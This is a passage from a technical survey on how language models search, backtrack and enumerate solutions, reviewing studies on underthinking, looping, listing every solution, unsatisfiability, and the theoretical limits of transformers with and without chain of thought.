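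The formula also treats the solver's misses as independent, but solutions in a tree share branches, so extra solutions help much less when they are close together. Suppose all five solutions at depth 30 lie below a single state at depth 20. The solver must keep the right branch 20 times in a row to reach any of them, so its chance of success is at most 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, while the formula gives 72%.

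Finally, the formula assumes that the solver has room for more than d × 2<sup>d</sup> moves, which is 32 billion at depth 30. A language model would run out of tokens long before that. The researchers did not estimate q for any model, so the formula illustrates a risk and does not predict real scores. Even with these corrections, if a solver overlooks needed branches at a steady rate, its success eventually falls exponentially with depth, though having many solutions delays the fall.

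### Dropping a good idea too early

Models may also waste effort by abandoning promising approaches. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this underthinking and studies it in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics and science questions. Another model split each response into "thoughts" wherever the approach changed, often at a word such as "alternatively". On average, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and changed approach 418% more often.

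This does not prove that the models abandoned useful ideas, since a model with no good ideas would also keep trying new ones. The researchers therefore used two other models to assess whether each thought could have led to the right answer. They concluded that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that could have.

That figure is weak evidence because the judges were given the correct answer and, in a check on 90 responses, accepted about 18% of the wrong thoughts. If these mistakes are independent, a response with six wrong thoughts has a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept. Many responses had more than six, since QwQ-32B-Preview used an average of 16 switching words on the 2024 AIME problems.

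In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of switching by making switching words less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. On the 2024 AIME, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words as before, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Hasty switching therefore seems to explain few of the stronger model's failures on that test.

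Models can also stay with a bad idea too long. *Re²* reports that after a poor start, models often fail even when they generate several times more tokens than they would need after a good one. It proposes training them to abandon such attempts and start again. The finding fits the earlier Bridges and Undead experiments, in which DeepSeek V3.2 had trouble abandoning a wrong partial solution. According to *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), models often disregard even a correct solution that researchers insert into their reasoning. A general rule to switch ideas more or less often would not solve this problem, because the model has to recognize which idea is worth pursuing.

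### Going over old ground

In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured repetition by turning chains of thought into trees whose nodes are partial solutions. The trace becomes a series of jumps between nodes. They count a response as "forgetting" if the model reaches the same endpoint twice, unless it returns only to check the answer. They tested five reasoning models from 2025 on competition mathematics and the Game of 24.

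All five models lost track of earlier attempts. They also kept searching after finding a correct solution, as the Apple team had seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet do. But an unsystematic search could still succeed. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta reached similar accuracy, although DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions that were further apart in the tree, while Grok tried fewer and got more of them right.

Broader search helped on the 24 game. Zeng and colleagues generated three responses per problem and picked the one with the longest average jumps between attempted solutions, without checking which was correct. QwQ-32B scored 82% this way, compared with 76% when they took the most common answer among the three.

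The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solved more 24 games than the ordinary models they came from, mainly because they made more attempts. The share of attempts that succeeded was similar. The reasoning models also forgot earlier attempts more often, but some of that increase may come from how the researchers counted forgetting. A single repeat marks a response as forgetful, and a response with more attempts has more chances to repeat one.

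*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 returns to assumptions it has already checked, which it calls "ruminating", and does so more on harder problems. Whether a model gets stuck in a loop depends partly on how its tokens are chosen. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that all the open models it tested looped when that choice involved little randomness. With no randomness, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while the larger model it had learned from barely looped.

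### Search trees in 2026

Two studies from 2026 extract search trees from models playing board games. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses Go problems in which the player must find the one move, or one of a few, that saves or kills a group of stones. The solver has to consider the opponent's best reply to each candidate move. The models either chose from four moves or had to find their own. *TsuGO* compares them with KataGo, a strong Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search, and with a conventional search that has no such guidance.

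| Solver | Easy, four options | Easy, open | Hard, four options | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Unguided search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |

Random guessing would score 25% with four options, so the models' results on hard problems are only slightly better than chance. Without options, the models also had to think of the right move themselves, and Kimi-K2.5 rarely found it on hard problems. Bai and colleagues place the models between unguided search and KataGo. On easy problems without options, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo, which the researchers limited to 200 search visits per problem.

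They also score how well each model searches. Half of the score depends on how little of the search tree goes to wrong moves, and the other half on how early the right move appears. They report that this score correlates with accuracy more strongly than token use does, but much of that correlation follows from how the score is defined. A solver that carefully refuted three tempting moves before choosing the right one would score badly. Some failures also came from misreading the board, which is not a search problem.

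*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers used GPT-5 to extract every move considered in 9,696 chains of thought from 14 models. The deepest line considered averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, depending on the model. An earlier study estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred this from the moves they played, so the figures are not directly comparable.

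Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference. They then used two formulas to predict each model's choice from its tree. The first used the whole tree and assumed that both players would choose their best replies. The second scored only the board immediately after each candidate move. The second formula predicted better for every model tested. It alone predicted the choice correctly on 1,236 turns, while the first alone did so on 512.

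Evidence on newer models comes from their actions rather than their chains of thought. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 50 interactive mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model solved more than 4. Every failure by the two newer models ended in a stall. Path length explained less than 2% of the variation in their progress, while a switch and gate hurt them much more. The study attributes their failures to treating an unfamiliar object as if it followed a familiar convention. This suggests that the models misunderstood the rules more than they lost their place in the search.

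Newer models can explore productively when the task is to discover the rules. *ExplorationBench* (2026) places them in invented worlds and lets them experiment. In one world, Claude Opus 5 went from 3.8% to 89% accuracy on new questions in its best run of three, but its worst run reached only 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent, with a best run of 88% and a worst of 74%. Discovering rules is a different ability from covering a search tree, and a model that explores well in one run may not do so in the next.

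### Is the written search the real one?

A model's reasoning trace can be an unreliable record of its search, because the model may write out branches that do not affect its choice or evaluate branches that it never writes down.

Chen and colleagues tested the first possibility by deleting paragraphs from finished chains of thought and having three models choose again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When they instead deleted the largest branch about another move, the choice changed on at most 1.2% of turns. The text therefore influenced the choice. But when they restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate effects, the choice changed on 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

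The future moves the models wrote out barely affected what they did. But a paragraph about the immediate move may contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the lookahead would then change little, even if it had mattered earlier.

A trace can even be useful without being a meaningful record. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes small models trained from scratch on search traces and their solutions. Models trained on corrupted traces, which were unrelated to the problem, performed about as well as those trained on correct ones. This result does not show that the traces of large models are meaningless.

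Models can also revise a choice without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through repeated internal steps instead of text. On multiple-choice questions, the model often favored a tempting wrong answer at first, then sometimes switched to another. Switching between a few given answers is much simpler than searching a deep tree, however.

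Outsiders usually see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, which may omit failed branches. Bai and colleagues drew their trees for Gemini 3.1 Pro from such summaries. Repeated attempts in a full trace clearly show that the model wasted tokens, but a tidy trace is only weak evidence that it searched thoroughly. The final output is a safer test of coverage, because a solution missing from a list that should contain all of them shows that the search was incomplete.

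## Can models list every solution?

To list every solution, a model has to cover every case, avoid repeats and stop when the list is complete. A missing solution is also easy to overlook, because checking each listed solution doesn't reveal it.

The letters of BOOK have 4! ÷ 2! = 12 distinct orderings, since swapping the two Os changes nothing. In alphabetical order they are:

```
BKOO  BOKO  BOOK  KBOO  KOBO  KOOB
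OBKO  OBOK  OKBO  OKOB  OOBK  OOKB
```

Here each entry determines the next. After BOOK, for example, no rearrangement of the last three letters gives a later word, so B gives way to K and the other letters go in alphabetical order, which makes KBOO. The list ends at OOKB because its letters already run backward through the alphabet. A writer who follows this order needs only the latest entry to continue, and cannot repeat one. Without a fixed order, the list might look like this:

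```
BOOK  KOOB  OKBO  OOBK  BOKO  OBOK
KBOO  OOKB  OKOB  BKOO  OKBO  KOBO
```

This list also has 12 entries, all valid, but OKBO appears twice and OBKO is missing. Finding the repeat can take up to 66 pairwise comparisons, and finding the omission requires working out which entries the list should contain.

### Fifteen words and one rule

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could list every solution in a task that required almost no search. They made 240 lists of 15 English words and paired each list with one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". The model either listed every word that fit the rule or judged each word separately. A program computed the correct answers, and in the main tests the models answered without chain of thought.

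The researchers scored both versions with F1, which for a list is

F1 = 2 × correct entries ÷ (entries given + entries that belong)

If five words fit and a model lists four, three of which are correct, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5) = 0.67. Wrong words and missing words both lower the score.

| Model | Listing | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
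| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Larger Qwen models did better at both tasks, but the gap remained, as it did in the next generation, Qwen3. Reasoning nearly closed the gap, even at the low setting the researchers used on 120 of the lists. They attribute this to the chain of thought, which lets a model go through the words one at a time and then copy out the matches, turning listing back into judging. The large gap therefore applies to lists written in a single pass. The experiment did not include longer lists, where a reasoning model might lose its place, as models do when counting identical items.

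Both versions give the model all 15 words, so it does not have to generate candidates. Poor spelling could still affect the word scores, so a repeat of the test used whole numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime". The 7B and 72B Qwen models judged every number correctly, yet scored only 0.70 and 0.79 when they had to list the matches.

It is less clear what goes wrong when the model writes the list. Of the words the 3B model wrote, 42% were not in the list it had been given, so many of its errors were in copying. Chen and colleagues then had the model mark every word as matching or not, so it no longer had to copy out a selection or decide when to stop. Scores rose, but were still 0.23 to 0.30 below those for separate judgments. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to constructing the set. But in this format, all the model does is make 15 judgments in one response, so the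 gap may come from the difficulty of making them together.

In a check on Qwen2.5 7B with and without instruction training, the models' lists averaged between 5.5 and 8.5 words, depending on the version and prompt, while the correct sets averaged 4.9. Many of the errors were therefore words that did not belong, so the models were not simply stopping early.

In two further tasks, the models had no short rule to apply. The first was listing synonyms. The share of dictionary-listed synonyms that the Qwen models produced rose from 23% at 3B to 58% at 72B, but the models remained much better at judging whether a given word was a synonym. The size of that gap is unreliable because the dictionary omits some synonyms. The second task was writing tests that accept every correct program for a problem. On 164 programming problems, the Qwen models' tests accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, although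 the same models judged individual programs fairly well. A closer check of the 14B model found that most of its faulty tests specified the wrong output, which is a different failure from leaving items off a list. Reasoning narrowed the gap between writing tests and judging programs for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not help GPT-5.1.

### Finding what is missing

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models can repair a faulty list of synonyms. They either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones, then asked a model what to remove and what to add. Qwen2.5 14B caught 86% of the wrong words but recovered only 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model recovered 38%, but also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each list that was already correct.

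The same thing happened when the full set of candidates was in view. When GPT-5.1 reviewed answers to the 15-word task, it recovered 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed an addition to 54% of the correct answers. The difference of about nine percentage points was within the margin of error. For wrong words, the corresponding difference was 30 points.

*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in answer set programming, where a program states facts and rules and a solver finds sets of conclusions that fit them. Each answer set is one solution, and it must contain every conclusion the program requires and none without support. In the study, 14 models judged whether candidate sets, averaging about 23 facts, were valid answer sets. Some candidates were correct, and others had one fact deleted, altered or added.

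The models accepted 59% of the correct sets but also 39% of those with a fact deleted, and they made fewer mistakes on the other changes. Ren and colleagues call this weakness a "completeness blind spot", although the models could partly distinguish complete sets from incomplete ones. These averages include weak models such as GPT-4o mini, and the strongest, DeepSeek-R1, did much better overall. The study tested whether models could recognize one complete solution, not whether they could list all the answer sets of a program.

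### Asking again, and imposing an order

Asking a model several times and merging the answers is a poor remedy for omissions if the model keeps giving the same solution. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, repeatedly sampled six open models on logic puzzles with known sets of solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up roughly 54–73% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% if the model had chosen evenly.

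In the three models studied most closely, the rarest of the six solutions appeared in only 4–10% of requests on average. Yet the models found it at least 95% of the time when extra clues ruled out the other five. At a 4% rate, it takes 74 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular solution at least once, compared with 17 if all six were equally likely. *HypoSpace*, a 2025 benchmark of problems with many valid explanations, likewise attributes low coverage to repeated samples that keep returning the same few valid answers.

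The models' favored solution was often the first one that a fixed-order search would reach. When Hou and Tang told models to search in a different order, their answers moved toward the first solution in that order. Randomizing the order of the search or of the puzzle's presentation made the answers more varied than asking for a random choice did. Asking directly for a different solution also helped, but four models still covered only 56–75% of the solutions by the second turn. Further requests might find more, since two answers cannot cover a puzzle with more than two solutions.

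Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, combined repeated requests with a structure imposed from outside the model. Their method, EVE, takes a description of an engineered system, such as a patent, and lists the ways its control could become unsafe. It first prompts a model up to four times, in different wording, to list every sensor or actuator in the document, and merges the answers. The model then checks each item, and a vote decides which to keep. They tested EVE on 100 patents with four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

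| Stage | Share of correct items found | Share of listed items that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two requests, merged | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| Four requests, merged | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four requests, then four checks | 81.4% | 73.8% |

The full method found 16 percentage points more of the correct items than a single request, and its lists were more accurate. But checking discarded some correct items along with the wrong ones, and the final lists still lacked almost a fifth of the correct items. Repeating the request also gave diminishing returns. If each request missed items independently, four requests would find 1 − 0.344<sup>4</sup>, or 98.6%, of them. The actual figure was 92.1%, which suggests that the requests often missed the same items.

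In the last stage, an external program loops through every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and failure type, and asks the model to describe each one. This produced an average of 110.8 cases per document, compared with 4.0 when a model listed them in one response. These figures don't measure how many cases were correct. The loop covers every combination of the listed parts, but it can't restore a part that the model missed. If a system has three sensors and the model finds two, a third of the combinations are left out.

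### Leaving something out or running out of room

A model may also give an incomplete list because it ran out of tokens. Ten different letters have 3,628,800 orderings, and listing them all at five tokens each would take about 18 million tokens, roughly 140 times the output limit of Claude Fable 5.2. But the matches in a 15-word list take only a few dozen tokens, so omissions there have another cause.

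Chen and Fleming argue that models would leave items out even with unlimited space, because a free-form list gives them no rule for deciding when it is complete. Their comparison of 4.0 cases with 110.8 does not test this, since the single responses may have been short because the models lacked space, lacked such a rule, or preferred to give a few examples. If the items are listed in a fixed order, a list that only ran out of room is complete up to its last entry, so a gap before that point shows an omission that lack of room does not explain. QwQ-32B left such a gap when it skipped several arrangements in the earlier example.

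### Showing that no solution exists

When the correct list is empty, the solver must still rule out every case. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested this by asking models whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies it. Most of the 12 models called nearly every formula satisfiable, which gives a high score whenever most of the formulas are. To prevent this, they paired formulas that had no solution with copies made satisfiable by one small edit, such as reversing a single term. A model got credit only if it judged both formulas in a pair correctly.

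GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables, which allow about 33.6 million assignments. With 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished, so time limits may explain much of the drop. By 25 variables, most of the models without special reasoning training scored below 20%. That is worse than the 25% expected from a coin toss for each formula, because these models leaned heavily toward one answer. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports the same tendency in Llama3-70B, which wrongly called 80% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable in one set of tests.

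GPT-5 did much better when each condition in the formula involved only two variables. A solver can prove that such a formula has no solution by following chains of implications, without trying every assignment. If assuming that a variable is true forces it to be false, and assuming that it is false forces it to be true, no solution exists.

Small arithmetic games allow a more complete search. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on the Game of 24, using 50 sets of numbers with a solution and 50 without. A program had determined which sets had solutions by searching every possible expression.

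| Model | Solved, when a solution existed | Recognized that none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 94.5% | 99% |

The training included unsolvable problems and penalized the model for calling a solvable one unsolvable. The improvement is large, but the test doesn't require proof that a problem is unsolvable, so a model can score well by trying for a while and then giving up. After the same training, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B recognized every unsolvable game but still failed 16% of the solvable ones. A model that reliably covered the whole tree would have found those solutions. GPT-5.1 showed the weakness of accepting verdicts without proof more clearly when asked to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the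 start. It recognized 82% of the impossible cases but solved only 8% of the possible ones.

None of these studies asked models for the total number of solutions to a problem. Even a correct total would be limited evidence that a model had found every solution, since a list can repeat one solution and omit another, as the second list of orderings of BOOK does. The studies also predate or leave out Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These three models can probably handle short lists, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced near-perfect word lists, but it is unknown how long a list can get before they start omitting items.

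## What can transformers compute and learn in principle?

A model might fail a puzzle because it cannot represent any method that solves it, because it never learned one, or because it ran out of tokens before finishing. For example, some setting of a model's parameters might perform depth-first search perfectly, but training might never find that setting. Even a model that had learned the search could not write out a billion steps within an output limit of 128,000 tokens.

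Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Theorists have proved a lot about what transformers can represent, but researchers mostly rely on experiments to find out what transformers learn.

### One pass through the layers

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text are updated at the same time: each one gathers information from other positions through attention, then updates its own list of numbers. A longer puzzle gives each layer more positions to process, but the number of layers stays the same.

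A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it resembles a circuit of logic gates with a fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that make this comparison exact. TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. If a transformer answers immediately and stores each value using a number of bits proportional to log n, it can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit.

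*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) proved a tighter limit for transformers whose precision stays constant, as it does on real hardware. In a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, a smaller class without majority gates. For example, none of them can correctly decide, for inputs of every length, whether more than half of the bits are 1.

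Several problems related to search probably lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>, including deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links and tracking five objects through a long series of swaps. This is unproven because theorists have not ruled out that TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed that question as open in August 2026.

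These limits also concern inputs that grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed. They do not rule out a model with dozens of layers solving every maze that fits in its prompt, and they cannot explain why a particular model loses count at 50 items.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, with the previous token added to its input. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant precision can compute anything a circuit of T gates can if it writes T steps. They then trained small transformers on four tasks: adding numbers and taking the remainder after division, combining a series of rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit. The addition can be done in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. The other three tasks probably require steps in sequence.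 The transformers could do them with a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but otherwise needed many layers or failed altogether.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of a given length adds:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> | Deciding which of two symbols is more common |
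| Proportional to log n | Slightly more, at most | None known |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading | Tracking five objects through n swaps |
| Proportional to n<sup>2</sup> | Some problems that need a record of places visited | Finding whether a one-way route exists |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

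The proof shows how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. The text never contains a copy of the current tape, so the transformer has to work out which symbol the machine is reading. It adds up all the moves to find the current position, finds the most recent step at that position, and looks up what the machine wrote there.

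Backtracking in text needs the same kind of lookup, which the theorem assumes is always exact. In the proof, attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others, while in real models it gives every position at least a little weight. The proof also uses a slightly modified architecture and lets precision increase as the text grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can also imitate any Turing machine, if their chains can be as long as needed. But that result, too, is about ideal parameters, and Guo and colleagues suspect that real attention gets less precise as text gets longer.

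### How long the chain has to be

In principle, then, a transformer with suitable parameters could carry out a long search by following a depth-first program step by step, for as long as it had room to write. The same results also limit how short the chain can be. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Turing machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens in roughly t<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>2</sup> steps. If every method for a problem needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> steps, t<sup>2</sup> must be about that large, so the chain needs around 2<sup>n/2</sup> tokens, or about a billion for n = 60.

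Some tasks, such as writing out every move in the Tower of Hanoi or listing every ordering of n letters, need exponentially long chains because the answer itself is that long. The work needed to find a single solution is harder to determine. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, no method solves every satisfiability problem in polynomial time, so chains of polynomial length are not enough for every logical formula, although many formulas are still easy.

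Until recently, theorists often made a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the hardest satisfiability problems need exponentially many steps. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only for formulas with more than 10<sup>10000</sup> variables, so it does not shorten any search that a language model could attempt. P ≠ NP remains unproved. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about algebraic formulas that Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP.

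### Erasing finished work

A long search often needs far less memory than time, as in the five-number Countdown game. But a chain of thought keeps everything, including failed branches.

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, let a model delete work it has finished. The model writes one marker when it begins a subproblem, another before it states the result, and a third when it is done. A simple program outside the model then removes the working and the markers and keeps the result. In Countdown, the effect might look like this:

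```
Before:  11, 22, 18   try 22 − 11 → 18, 11   sum 29, difference 7, product 198   result: 22 − 11 fails
After:   11, 22, 18   22 − 11 fails
```

Subproblems can contain other subproblems, so the text behaves much like the stack of a conventional program.

The researchers trained small transformers on solutions written by search programs, with and without erasing. The transformers could read at most 2,048 tokens at a time. One task was satisfiability, and another used quantified formulas, which must hold whether some of their variables are true or false. The third was Einstein's puzzle, a logic-grid puzzle that asks who owns the fish.

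| Task | Longest text without erasing | Longest text with erasing | Accuracy without erasing | Accuracy with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens | 25% | 97% |

On quantified formulas with 10 variables, erasing cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649, and the model again got every test problem right.

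The accuracy comparison is lopsided, because a model that can read only 2,048 tokens is unlikely to be able to use a solution of 151,192. For a fairer test, Yang and colleagues removed the reading limit and trained both versions on quantified formulas with three to six variables. The version that erased its work still learned with less computation, since it had less text to process at each step. On Einstein's puzzle, 97% of its answers were right, although only 78% of its reasoning steps matched those of the program it had learned from.

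Their theorem quantifies the memory saving. If a Turing machine solves a problem in T steps using S cells of tape, a suitable transformer that erases its work can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to T while holding at most a number proportional to S at any time. To achieve both, it condenses its text only when the condensed version would be less than half as long. Condensing after every token would also save memory, but the constant rewriting would be much slower.

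Erasing tokens leaves fewer in the context but does not reduce the total number the model has to write. If the model wrongly records that a branch has failed, it has also erased the working that might have revealed the mistake. The problems in these experiments were small, since 10 variables allow only 1,024 assignments.

### Learning to search a graph

Whether a transformer learns a good search method depends heavily on its training examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find routes in graphs made of points joined by one-way links, with no loops. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a route to the goal without writing out any intermediate steps. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a solver must check before it can tell the right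 direction from a wrong one.

Random graphs made poor training material because most needed a lookahead of only one or two. A model trained on them did badly at a lookahead of five, even though it had seen some such problems. In a second, balanced training set, all lookaheads were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A transformer with only six layers trained on this set became nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 points, including graphs of other kinds.

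To see how it did this, they altered individual attention weights and traced which ones affected the answer. The model had learned what they call path merging. Each point keeps a list of the points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges lists. On the route A → B → C → D → E, it works like this:

```
At first        A reaches B             C reaches D
After 1 merge   A reaches B, C          C reaches D, E
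After 2 merges  A reaches B, C, D, E
```

The distance covered can double at every layer, so a few layers can cover a long distance. This method accounted for nearly all the examples the researchers examined. Unlike depth-first search, it extends every list at once and never has to return from a dead end. But the trained model did not always merge the largest lists available, which helps explain why a version trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing beyond.

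Larger graphs were much harder to learn. With the model's size fixed, fewer of 14 training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. Making the model bigger did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 points, a model's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed. Writing out the search helped only partly. When the task was to predict the next step of a depth-first search, three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Bigger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so they saved none overall.

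Saparov and colleagues trained tiny transformers from scratch on one task, and they acknowledge that much larger models or other training methods might do better. The experiments are good evidence that a transformer can represent a search it has trouble learning, but weaker evidence about commercial models, which learn from far more varied text.

Scale did help in a later experiment. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained transformers to predict whether one point in a graph could be reached from another. The graph stayed the same throughout training and never appeared in the prompt, so the model had to learn it from many pairs of points labeled yes or no. The transformers did well on grids whose links all lead up or right, and larger models did better. They struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, where increasing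 model size did not help as much.

On grids, a model that learns coordinates for each point can tell whether one point leads to another without searching. For example, (2, 3) leads to (5, 4) because neither coordinate decreases, but not to (5, 1) because the second one does. Separate chains have no such simple coordinates, since a point far along one chain cannot be reached from the start of another. The success on grids is therefore consistent with the earlier failures, and it suggests that transformers learn connectivity most easily on graphs where a comparison can replace the search.

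### The star-graph argument

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 struggled with compositional tasks, which require combining many intermediate results. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, GPT-4 did worse when the task contained longer sequences of results that depended on one another. GPT-4 also failed Einstein's puzzle with five houses, even when its prompt included worked examples. Yang and colleagues trained a far smaller transformer to solve the same kind of puzzle, so GPT-4's failure did not come from a limit on all transformers.

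Dziri and colleagues also make a version of the argument that small errors multiply over many steps, which is the reasoning behind the formula p<sup>H</sup>. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, object that this argument assumes the model has already learned to predict each step accurately. If it has, an outside program could check each step and backtrack after a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted to show that ordinary training can fail to teach the model to predict each step accurately.

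Their example is a star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a center:

```
       ┌→ 8 → 2 → 6
   5 ──┤
       └→ 3 → 9 → 4        start: 5    goal: 4    answer: 5, 3, 9, 4
```

The only decision is the first one, between 8 and 3. A solver that works backward from the goal avoids it, because only one link leads into each of 4, 9 and 3.

During ordinary training, a model predicts each token of the correct answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. Once it has seen 5 and 3, it can predict 9 by following the link from 3, and then 4 by following the link from 9, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Because the cheat works for every later token, the model can learn to plan only from the first choice.

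That choice is very hard to learn by itself. To make it, the model has to trace the path back from the goal through several operations, and one wrong operation leads to the wrong answer. With ten candidates for each of five operations, there would be 100,000 possible sequences, and training would give no credit for a partly correct one.

The experiments matched this account. The researchers trained a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 examples. All of them learned to choose a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Yet even models trained from scratch could learn the task when they had to write the answer backward, from goal to start. The networks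 could therefore represent a solution that training on forward answers had failed to teach them.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the earlier answer tokens during training to make the cheat impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not learn even the training examples.

Later work has mostly confirmed the failure and found ways around it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to the way next-token training searches for a solution. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two paths, however many examples they saw. Models trained to predict one additional token ahead reached 100% with 500,000 examples. These models worked backward from the goal. They also did better than ordinarily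 trained models on a tree that branched at every step, where the Clever Hans cheat is impossible, so multi-token prediction must do more than remove the cheat.

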